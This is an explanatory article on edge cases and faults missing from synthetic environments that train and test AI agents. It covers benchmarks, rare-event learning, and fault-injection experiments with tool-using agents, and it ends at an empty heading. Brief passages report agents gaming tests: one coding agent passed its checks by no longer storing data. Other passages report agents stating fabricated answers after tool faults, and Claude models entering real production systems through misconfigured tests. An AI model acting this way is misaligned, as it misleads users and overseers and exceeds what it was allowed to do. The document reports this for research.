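# Edge cases and emergent behaviours missing from the synthetic environments that train and test AI agents

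## What is a synthetic environment, and how can it leave things out?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions and observing their results. Many current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools, which are programs the model can call to look up an order, send a message or run code. Others steer vehicles or robots. Developers usually train and test an agent in a synthetic environment, which is an artificial world that stands in for the setting where the agent will work. They build these environments by hand or generate them with a program or a language model. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

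Developers use synthetic environments mostly for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a reward, can require thousands of interactions with the same system, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent World Model* that many services have no public interface for an agent to practise on. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example that training a driving system on real roads would be slow and would risk accidents. They add that hand-built substitutes are costly and contain a limited range of scenarios. Synthetic environments therefore tend to lack rare situations and much of what happens only when people, systems and other agents interact.

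### An agent and its world in four elements

Researchers commonly model the exchange between an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process, in which the world's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken. At each step, the agent receives an observation o, which usually reveals only part of the present state s, and chooses an action a. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function scores the action or its outcome. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each available action based on the history of the episode so far. Training adjusts π to raise the expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

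Whoever builds an environment has to decide what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward.

### One τ-bench task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test, illustrates these elements with two simulated customer service desks, one for a shop and one for an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 product types and 1,000 orders. The shop agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy it must follow. The test includes 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

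In one shop task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi has received an order and wants to exchange his mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and his smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is available, he will take one without a backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go. The agent never sees the instruction containing these details. It goes to a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and sees the conversation but none of the agent's tool calls.

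The simulated Rossi gives his order number and asks about a couple of exchanges. The policy requires the agent to identify him first, so the agent asks for his email address. He declines to share it and offers his name and postcode instead, which the agent passes to a lookup tool. He then describes the keyboard. The agent retrieves the order and the product list, finds that the version he wants is out of stock, and offers two alternatives. He picks the one with no backlight. The agent states the details, gets the explicit yes that the policy requires, and calls the exchange tool for the keyboard.

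That call is the mistake, because the policy allows only one exchange call per order and requires the agent to collect every item before making it. When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the agent finds a suitable model, gets his consent and calls the tool again. The tool returns an error because the first exchange changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent then transfers the customer to a human colleague.

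A program scores each episode by comparing the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In this case, the correct action was a single exchange covering both items. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the task required, such as a refund amount. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the Rossi episode scores 0. The comparison is fair only if exactly one final database is correct, so the benchmark's builders ran trial conversations and reworded each instruction until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained.

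Because the simulated user words things differently on each run, an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent with three successes in four trials has a pass^1 of 3/4 but a pass^2 of 3/6, or 1/2.

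In Markov decision process terms, the agent observes messages and tool results, and it acts by calling tools or writing to the customer. The transition combines ordinary Python functions, which return the same result for the same database and call, with a simulated user, whose replies vary. The reward is the check at the end. A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telecom desk. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how the user there can also operate tools, much as a caller to technical support restarts a router while the adviser looks at the account.

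### A generated environment

People designed the τ-bench environments and checked each task, which limits how many can be made. Agent World Model automates this work. Wang and colleagues start with the names of 100 popular websites and have a language model expand them into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. A filter keeps scenarios in which users create, read, update and delete records. It also removes near-duplicates and limits the number of scenarios from the more common categories.

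For each scenario, the model writes ten user tasks and then builds the rest of the environment from them. It designs a database that can support the tasks and fills it with sample records so that each task is feasible from the start. It then writes the tools, aiming for the smallest set that makes every task possible. The average environment has about 35 tools, 18 or 19 database tables and roughly 2,000 lines of code. If a piece of code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model for another attempt, up to five times.

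Finally, the model writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after the episode. The same model, GPT-5 in the published version, then judges the outcome using the result of that check and the record of what the agent did. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed task and 0 for anything else. A wrongly formatted tool call ends the episode immediately with a reward of −1.

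Building each world outward from its ten tasks keeps it coherent, but it then contains little that those tasks do not need. Wang and colleagues assume the user has already logged in, so their environments contain no access control. They also leave out conversation with the user, requests the agent should refuse, and deliberately corrupted data or malicious tool output.

Some other synthetic environments use a language model instead of a program to determine the outcome of each action. The model writes each tool's response as the episode goes along, which makes the environment flexible but liable to contradict itself. A driving simulator computes the motion of vehicles and the readings of a car's sensors moment by moment, so its gaps concern physics, perception and the behaviour of other road users more than records and rules.

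### Edge cases, emergent behaviour and coverage

An edge case is a situation that is rare in ordinary use and calls for different behaviour from the usual. One example is a customer asking to return a parcel that the courier has marked as delivered to the wrong house. Such a request may come only once a year, and the agent must handle it differently from an ordinary return. An order from a customer with an unusual surname is also rare, but it isn't an edge case, because the agent should treat it like any other order.

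Emergent behaviour is system behaviour that arises from interactions between parts and does not appear when each part is tested alone. Two cautious self-driving cars may each yield correctly at a junction, yet block it when they meet because each waits for the other. Such behaviour cannot arise among customers in the τ-bench shop, because only the agent's own calls change the database during an episode. For example, another shopper cannot buy the last clicky keyboard while Rossi is deciding.

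Coverage is the share of important situations that an environment or set of tests contains. Calculating it requires knowing the total number of important situations. Engineers often narrow that total by stating an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, tasks, users) under which a system is meant to work, but nobody has a full list even within those limits. Statisticians use the term missing mass for the probability that the next situation will be of a kind not seen before.

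The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in a synthetic environment and in the real setting it represents. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same measure in simulation and in reality. A positive value means the agent does worse in reality. But a small value does not show that an environment has good coverage. If an agent fails at something that occurs in one real episode in a thousand, its average success rate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, however serious the failure.

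### Four places where something can be missing

Liu and colleagues propose sorting the differences between synthetic and real settings by the four elements. Their paper is more a research agenda than a report of new experiments. They borrow the scheme and some remedies from robotics. One of these remedies, domain randomisation, randomly varies an environment's properties during training so that the agent does not depend on any one setting.

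Observations in a synthetic environment are usually too clean. Real customers mistype, change the subject and dictate messages that speech recognition garbles. Robotics has the same problem. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes simulators in which the agent perceives the full state of the world, whereas a real sensor misses part of it.

Liu and colleagues' longest example concerns language. A customer asks in Chinese for tomorrow's weather in Beijing. The agent understands the request and picks the right weather tool, but it copies the city's name from the question in Chinese characters. The tool accepts only English names, so the call fails even though its meaning is correct. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, call this argument language mismatch and note that the standard measures of tool calling do not capture it. The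 visible error is an invalid action, but Liu and colleagues classify it under observation because the message the agent receives differs from those in the mostly English benchmarks. They classify omissions by where the synthetic environment differs from the real one, which may be earlier than the point where the agent goes wrong.

Synthetic environments most often simplify an agent's actions by leaving out clutter. For example, a synthetic shop offers one refund tool, but a real company may have three, including two left over from older software. Their names are similar and their descriptions are incomplete, so the agent has to figure out which one still works.

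Transitions in synthetic environments tend to succeed more reliably than those in real services, which can time out or return incomplete responses. For example, a payment system might charge a customer's card and then lose the connection before confirming the payment. An agent that tries again would charge the card twice. Some test builders add such conditions through fault injection, deliberately making tools or systems fail during a test to see how the agent responds.

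Rewards can leave out things that matter to the people an agent serves. If the reward depends only on the answer, an agent that looks up an address through a paid service gets full marks even when a free service has the same address. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in τ-bench. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but the final database is the same as if it had asked, so the episode can still score 1.

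Some gaps can fit more than one element. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), which deliberately disturbs agents' tool use at four similar points, groups faulty tool output with observations, whereas Liu and colleagues treat an incomplete response as a matter of transition. Emergent behaviour fits the scheme least well. For any one agent, the other agents are part of how the world responds, so leaving them out is a gap in the transition. But if they learn and adapt, the response to a given action changes over time, and a fixed transition function describes it badly. Li and colleagues find existing environments poorly suited to settings with several agents.

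### Absent, inaccurate or unhandled

Even when we know which element is at fault, we still need to identify the kind of failure, because three kinds are easy to confuse and need different repairs.

A situation may be absent from the environment. The worlds in Agent World Model contain no permissions, so an agent trained only in them has never practised what to do when a user lacks permission to see a record. Adding the situation fixes this, but someone has to think of it first.

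A synthetic environment may include a situation but model it inaccurately. Simulated users can differ from the people they stand for, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Simulation*. The environment's code can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs in their generated environments by hand and attributed 44 percent of them to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as an empty value or a number at the edge of its permitted range. An agent that tries such an input gets a response that a well-built service would not give. More practice in that environment could make matters worse, because the agent would learn from the incorrect response.

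Or the environment may represent a situation accurately, but the agent has not learned to handle it, as in the Rossi episode. The policy and the tool's description both stated the one-exchange rule, so the agent had everything it needed, but it still went ahead with a single item. Training on this situation might fix that, but adding more situations to the shop would not.

All three cases produce the same score of 0. Zheng and colleagues note that the final result of a task cannot show where in a tool call the trouble began, and they separately score the choice of tool, the values supplied to it and the handling of its reply. Often someone has to read the episode to find the cause. Yao and colleagues did so for a sample of failed shop tasks and found that a few of the apparent agent errors came from typos or ambiguities in the simulated user's instructions, which they then corrected. Even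 the Rossi transcript is not a clear example of a single case. The agent had broken a real rule, but the error message on the second call did not help it find that out. The message stated that a non-delivered order cannot be exchanged, although the order had been delivered, and the agent passed this contradiction on to its human colleague as the reason for the handover.

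## Why do rare situations go missing?

Developers can find an inaccurate environment or an agent's mistake by reading failed episodes, but a situation that is missing from the environment leaves no episode to read. Some situations are missing by chance, and others because of how developers build environments, because things that react are hard to simulate, or because of assumptions that nobody wrote down.

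### Too few episodes

If a situation occurs with probability p in each episode and episodes are independent, the probability that it never occurs in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. For a situation that occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes, this probability is about 90 percent for 1,000 episodes and about 37 percent for 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

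A single rare situation may not matter much, but a real service has many of them. If there are 1,000 different edge cases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given episode, about one episode in ten contains at least one, so edge cases occur every day in a busy service. Yet a run of 10,000 episodes will, on average, miss about 370 of the 1,000.

Repeating the same tasks does not help find rare situations. Running each of τ-bench's 165 tasks 100 times gives 16,500 episodes but still only 165 customer problems, because only the wording changes between runs. The formula applies only if N counts fresh draws from the situations real users would bring.

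### The curse of rarity

Even when a rare situation occurs in training, an agent may learn almost nothing from it. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Safety-critical events are so infrequent, and the driving environment has so many variables, that most driving data contain little information about these events.

The name echoes the older "curse of dimensionality", which concerns only the number of variables. Approximating a function of d variables to within an error ε can take on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations, so each added variable multiplies the number needed. Deep learning works surprisingly well despite this, and programs have mastered Go even though it has an enormous number of possible positions. But every game of Go ends in a win or a loss that can be used in training, whereas most car journeys include nothing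 relevant to safety.

An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022), contains the mathematics. Training improves a neural network by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase the reward. The estimate is an average over many samples. Liu and Feng divide the samples into ordinary events, whose contributions average out to zero, and critical events, which carry the useful information. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero leaves the expected estimate unchanged but makes it much less noisy. If critical events make up a share ρ of the samples, and individual contributions are about as large in both groups, including the ordinary contributions makes the variance at least 1/ρ times as large, which is at least a million times when one sample in a million is critical.

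In a toy example, each ordinary episode pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, and each rare episode, 1 in 10,000, pushes it up by 1. After 10,000 episodes, the rare episode has pushed the parameter up by 1, while the random pushes typically add up to about 100 in one direction or the other. The useful push grows in proportion to the number of episodes, N, and the noise from ordinary episodes grows only in proportion to √N, so the two become equal after about 100 million episodes.

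The factor of 1/ρ depends on the assumption that contributions are about equally large. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. A crash with a heavy penalty would probably stand out more, which would reduce the problem. Without the assumption, they prove only that including the ordinary samples never reduces the noise.

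Training only on rare events requires someone to decide which events to include. A driving agent needs near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on both the manoeuvres that worked and those that failed. Much of a crash recording may also be uneventful driving before another road user does something dangerous.

Group relative policy optimisation, a common method of training language models, has a related weakness. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the others. Li and colleagues give the advantage of attempt i as (r_i − μ)/(σ + δ), where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant to prevent division by zero. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Answer Correction with Verifiable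 Rewards* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about driving scenes with eight attempts per question, found that by the end of a 500-step run every group had reached this state, with all eight answers right, as on easy scenes, or all eight wrong, as on difficult edge cases. A model that gets an edge case right one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about 66 percent of the time.

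The paper suggests giving more weight to questions about hazards, or replacing right-or-wrong rewards with graded ones. Extra weight would not help a group in which every answer failed, because eight equal rewards stay equal when multiplied by the same number. Graded rewards could help, because a nearly correct answer would earn more than a hopeless one.

Rare events can also go missing from the training objective when it uses averages. Some methods for safe reinforcement learning limit the average harm per episode. *BCPPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to avoid rare but very harmful outcomes, points out that an agent can stay within the limit while causing no harm in 95 percent of episodes and harm of size L in the rest, as long as 0.05L is no larger than the limit. With a limit of 25, the agent could cause harm of 500 in one episode out of 20.

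### Conditions that arrive together

Many edge cases are combinations of conditions. Suppose a courier's tracking service is down in one episode in 1,000, and a customer asks to redirect a parcel already on its way equally often. If these conditions are independent, they coincide once in a million episodes. But one storm can cause both, by cutting the power to the courier's computers and closing the road to the customer's house. If half the tracking failures come with a request to redirect a parcel, the combination occurs once in 2,000 episodes, 500 times as often.

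A storm can cause several rare conditions at once, so an environment that draws each condition separately will contain too few of the combinations that storms produce. It will also contain some that never occur, such as snow on the road during a heatwave. To draw the conditions jointly, a developer has to know how often they occur together, but there are few records of rare conditions to learn this from. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and 30 conditions already form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The shared cause can also be the agent itself, since many copies of one agent may make the same mistake at the same time.

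Crash records give some idea of how often conditions coincide. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found two or more factors in about 20 percent of the crashes it covered. That figure includes only crashes that journalists chose to report, and it does not show whether the factors had a common cause.

### What the construction method rules out

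Chance and correlation matter only for situations that an environment can produce. In many synthetic environments, a given edge case has zero probability, so running more episodes will not produce it.

One reason is that a template fixes the shape of a task, such as exchanging one item in an order for another, and a program fills in only the details. The program can produce thousands of tasks with different products and prices without including one about a parcel delivered to the wrong house. Automatic generation widens the range, and some newer systems make tasks harder or add scenarios as the agent improves. But Li and colleagues find that methods for checking whether a generated environment works correctly are well established, while ways of measuring its diversity, complexity and fidelity have been studied much less, so a developer can more easily tell that a synthetic shop works than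 that it resembles a real one.

Requiring a checkable answer further narrows the range of situations. Allowing only one correct final database state per task, as τ-bench does, makes scores reliable but excludes requests that two sensible employees would handle differently.

### Repairing generated websites

Generated environments also contain plain mistakes. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 small websites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government, with 6,842 tasks in total. The average website had 12.4 defects. A search program could find a successful sequence of actions for only 48.6 percent of the tasks.

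One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The shop listed the mouse at $24.99 but priced it at $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button did not change the cart, and no button placed the order. An agent would fail this task however well it acted, and training would count the failure against the agent.

Zhang and colleagues repair such websites before training begins. Simple programs check links and database fields, and four instances of GPT-4 look for defects in layout, content, consistency and feasibility. A repair program then fixes the defects, starting with those that have the widest effects, until every task has at least one route to success. This takes about 18 minutes per website and raises the share of feasible tasks to 94.8 percent. Because the same kind of search guides the repairs and measures the result, they also checked a sample with a separately written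 search program, which gave 92.9 percent. Replaying some of the tasks by hand gave 91.7 percent.

They then trained a small agent on 350 of the websites and tested it on others. The agent succeeded in 58.7 percent of tasks with the full method, but only 38.5 percent when they left out the feasibility check. They also put defects back into repaired websites to see which did the most harm. Missing buttons and inaccessible forms damaged learning most. Wrong content was more common but often had only a modest effect.

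The agent also did better on three outside benchmarks, without further training on any of them:

| Training websites | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, with rewards for partial progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repair without the additional rewards accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena it accounts for 2.3 of the 6.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Because all three benchmarks are artificial, these results are good evidence that agents learn more from repaired websites, but they do not show how well the agents would do on live ones.

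Live websites also have many of the defects that Zhang and colleagues describe, such as a checkout link that leads to an error page, a price field that reads "TBD", a product that costs $49 in one place and $59 in another, and a button that does not respond. A deployed agent will meet all of these, and the right response is often to tell the user or ask which price applies. The repair program copies one price to every page, so the agent never practises reporting the conflict or asking about it. The rule that every task must have a route to success also removes tasks that an agent should report as impossible.

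Zhang and colleagues find that only 2.7 percent of repairs were made in response to a false alarm. But they count two conflicting prices as a genuine defect, so this figure doesn't measure how many realistic flaws the repairs remove. They did not test whether agents trained on repaired websites cope worse with faulty ones.

Keeping the original websites would not solve the problem. An agent learns something useful from a price conflict only if it is rewarded for the right response, and in the original mouse shop every response scored as a failure. It may be better to repair a website first and then put back selected faults, each with its own definition of success. Zhang and colleagues showed that putting faults back is practical, but they did so to measure the harm to learning and did not reward agents for dealing with the faults.

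### Things that react

Some situations are missing because nobody can simulate them well. In 2026, Timothy Lee compared two robot tasks in the newsletter Understanding AI. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and reported that a real robot could then walk without adjustments. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way. Brian Machado, who heads the robotics company Bracket Bot, explained that in walking, "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer and a hand exert forces on each other throughout the swing, and a small error in the simulated friction can favour a technique that fails in reality. Lee says ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine pose similar problems, and considers people and animals far harder to simulate.

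A developer can describe a floor once, but for an object that reacts, they have to specify a response to every action the agent might take, including actions nobody has tried. Each response also changes the situation in which the agent acts next, so small errors can build up over an episode. Records of past conversations are of limited help in simulating people, because they contain only reactions to what earlier staff did. If no employee ever asked a customer for the same document four times, the records don't show how customers would respond.

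Part of the difficulty in the hammering example was discovering a complicated sequence of actions by trial and error. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, by Lee's colleague Kai Williams, describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail in simulation. Rewarding only success did not work. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, the robot learned after 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. These failures happened inside the simulator, so they are weak evidence about its accuracy. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* (2026) describes significant progress in the physics engines that power robot simulators, and identifies creating rich and diverse virtual worlds as a remaining challenge.

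Lee extends his argument to office work. Go, programming and mathematics have exact rules, so skills that a model learns in an artificial setting carry over to real problems, but most professions also involve clients and colleagues. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, a model receives a document that describes a task and produces another document. The best score rose from 47.6 percent to more than 85 percent in about a year, but the tasks don't include a client who changes their mind halfway through. Lee expects agents to be slow to transform such professions. This is a forecast based on an analogy, and GDPval does not settle it. The benchmark's format does show how a test can cover the part of a job that is easy to check and omit the work with clients and colleagues.

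### Assumptions nobody wrote down

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the database about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so it kept only the pattern's starting number and recalculated each value when a test read it.

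Krentsel and colleagues explain this with two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements developers write down. The model gap is the difference between the real conditions in which software runs and the model, or description, of those conditions that developers test under. The requirements for the database never stated that it had to keep whatever values users supplied, and the tests used predictable values that real users would not send. Correcting either omission would leave the other in place. For an agent in training, the reward and the written policy serve as the requirements, and the synthetic environment serves as the model.

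A mathematical proof shows only that a program meets the stated requirements under the stated conditions, so it cannot close these gaps. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People leave some expectations unstated, and few would think to specify that a database must store data. They discover other expectations only when something happens. For example, a manager may realise that four-figure refunds need human approval only after seeing an agent pay one. Reasoning within a model of the world cannot reveal what the model omits, and a more detailed model still leaves things out.

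Small, closed problems are an exception. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a tester can check that every pair gives the right sum. But that check doesn't cover timing or what happens when the circuit gets hot.

Sometimes the unstated assumption is that the test environment matches its description. Krentsel and colleagues cite three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the production systems of three organisations. The models' instructions had said there was no internet access, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The requirements did not tell them to stop if the environment did not match its description.

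Consulting the right people can reveal some assumptions. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of a medical device for patients, which a company cannot adequately test with trained nurses alone. He also warns that a second AI agent reviewing the same incomplete requirements may miss what the first one missed. CRA's *Beyond Code* (2026), a report on AI and software engineering, calls for research into tools that ask users questions to find out what they have left unsaid.

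### Could agents cope anyway?

These omissions would matter little if agents handled unfamiliar situations well, and some evidence suggests they can. Figure's robot walked on real floors, and Zhang and colleagues' agent improved on websites it had never seen. People usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out, without practising most of the emergencies they might face. Liu and Feng list reasoning from ordinary events to rare ones as a possible remedy for the curse of rarity, but consider its use in safety-critical systems an open problem.

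Leaving a situation out of training is harmless only if the agent can tell from its observations that the situation is different, and can work out the right response from something it has practised or been told. This is plausible for a new product or an unfamiliar road layout. It is less plausible for an edge case, because the habits that training rewarded may lead to the wrong response. For example, an agent trained only on feasible tasks has been rewarded for persisting and never for stopping, so it may keep trying when a task is impossible.

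The agent would also have to generalise towards what people intended. Greater ability does not close a requirement gap, and a more capable agent may find shortcuts, like the one in the database, that a weaker agent would miss. Finally, developers would need evidence that the agent copes with the missing situations. They cannot get it from a test environment with the same omissions as the training environment, because the agent would score the same there whether or not it could handle those situations. They have to test it on situations that they deliberately kept out of training.

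## What happens when tools fail or conditions change?

Technical faults are among the missing situations that are easier to test, because engineers already know many of them and a program can trigger them on demand. The table lists common faults and rule changes, with examples from an imaginary customer service desk.

| Condition | Example | Does the agent see an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The order lookup does not reply within the time limit | Yes |
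| Unavailable tool | The refund service is down, or the agent lacks permission to use it | Yes |
| Malformed answer | An order record breaks off in the middle of a line | Sometimes |
| Partial answer | A customer has 40 orders and the tool returns 20 | No |
| Changed format | The "price" field now gives pence instead of pounds | Sometimes |
| Stale information | The stock count dates from yesterday | No |
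| Plausible wrong answer | The tool returns another parcel's delivery date | No |
| Lost reply | A refund goes through but the confirmation never arrives | Yes, but a misleading one |
| Rule change midway | The refund limit drops while the agent is handling a request | No |

The right response also depends on how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces a test called ToolMaze, sorts faults by whether they produce an error message and whether they are temporary. After a brief timeout, the agent should try again. If a service has shut down for good, the agent needs to find another tool or report that it can't do the task. When a wrong answer comes with no error message, the agent has to think to check it.

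### How fault injection works

In fault injection, testers usually place a small program between the agent and its tools. The program intercepts each tool call and can pass it on unchanged, delay it, return an error instead of calling the tool, or alter the tool's reply. Whether it interferes often depends on a random draw that testers can repeat. The program also logs which faults the agent met.

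Testers have to choose the type of fault, the calls it affects and how long it lasts, then run the same tasks with and without faults and compare the results. A careful experiment also includes runs in which the program that injects the faults is active but changes nothing, in case the program itself affects the agent.

### MCP-Injector

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments so far to use this method. Its program, MCP-Injector, works with any tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

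The mix of faults is meant to be realistic and is based on public discussions about 1,774 open-source MCP projects. GPT-4o classified 57,240 threads by the type and duration of the failure, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand as a check. In the mix, 71 percent of faults are explicit errors, 19 percent are wrong or badly formed content, and 10 percent are delays or missing replies. About 91 percent are permanent, meaning the tool keeps failing in the same way each time the agent calls it.

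The experiment used 25 tasks and two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's planning and tool calls: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and a loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench that plans several steps and then carries them out. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times under each of three conditions (no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector that caused faults), for a total of 1,350 runs. GPT-4o mini scored each completed run five times, and the researchers took the median. Runs that crashed or ran out of time under faults scored 0.

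Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Depending on the model and framework, 88 to 97 percent of runs still finished with faults, compared with 95 to 100 percent without them. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the score fell by 57 percent. Faults therefore usually led to poor answers, which a company may find harder to notice than crashes.

The faults lowered scores by 97 percent on a task that needed live data about video games and by 82 percent on one that needed a long chain of calls about national parks, but by only 19 percent on unit conversion. In one unit conversion run, the agent worked everything out from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for its use of tools. Runs like this were almost as common without faults, so the faults did not cause most of them. However, these runs make the scores under faults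 look better than they would if every task required a working tool.

### Does a larger model cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger model tolerated faults better. They measured how much of its normal performance each model kept by dividing each run's score under faults by its score without them. The estimated difference between the models was almost zero (−0.009), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

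Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1 percent of its runs and the smaller model finished 95.6 percent. About half of this gap also appeared without faults, and the rest could be due to chance. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, 4.6 on average compared with 3.9. When it finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's.

The two models also did about equally well without faults, scoring 8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs. Since the larger model was hardly better at these tasks, the comparison is a weak test of whether ability helps. The experiment did not include the strongest models of 2026, so we can infer little about them from the result.

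The choice of framework may matter more. After a failure, agents in the MCP-Bench loop tended to switch to another tool, while agents in the other two frameworks more often stopped calling tools and answered. LangChain agents lost 4.26 points under faults, and agents in the other frameworks lost almost a point more. But agents in the MCP-Bench loop encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain agents, so the difference may come from the number of faults rather than how the frameworks handle errors. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

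### Permanent and passing faults

How far scores fell depends heavily on the choice to use mostly permanent faults. If the only tool with the necessary data fails for good, no agent can complete the task, however well it responds. Public discussions also overrepresent lasting faults, because people seldom report a tool that failed once and then worked. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix as a stress test. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment shows almost nothing about brief interruptions.

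An earlier test, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), had more favourable results. It covered 1,280 episodes of scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The faults included timeouts, request limits, partial responses and changed data formats. ReAct agents, which use a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent). Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52 (67 percent). With so few faults, the difference between the designs could be due to chance.

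It is harder to tell how much the faults reduced overall success in ReliabilityBench. Gupta reports falls of 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. But the paper's results imply exactly the same falls from rewording users' requests, so these figures may not measure the effect of faults at all. The recovery counts are more useful and suggest that agents can often recover from a fault when retrying works.

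Agents can also get stuck retrying. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites the Loud/Quiet benchmark, in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 percent of trials.

### Wrong answers with no error message

Agents have more trouble when a tool appears to have worked. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault and gave every task another route to the right answer. Four models made 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The researchers used a fifth model to compare each final answer with the known correct one.

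The table gives the results for six of the fault types, averaged over the four models.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
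| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one partial-data run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's reply contained nothing the fault could change.

Kaynar and colleagues considered whether the pressure of many failed attempts leads agents to make up answers, and found the opposite. When a tool kept returning a visible error, agents that repeated the call three or more times gave a false answer in 7 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it at most once. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. Most seem to have accepted the data because it looked plausible.

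A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only the tool's reply. Agents gave false answers in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16 percent when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

More capable models gave more correct answers in faulted runs. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models was correct in 33 percent of these runs, against 19 percent for the smaller one. DeepSeek-V4 reached 68 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 63 percent. These figures also reflect mistakes each model would make without faults, so they do not isolate fault tolerance in the way Iannillo and colleagues tried to. DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four, still gave a false answer in 27 percent of its partial-data runs.

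### Ways to catch silent errors

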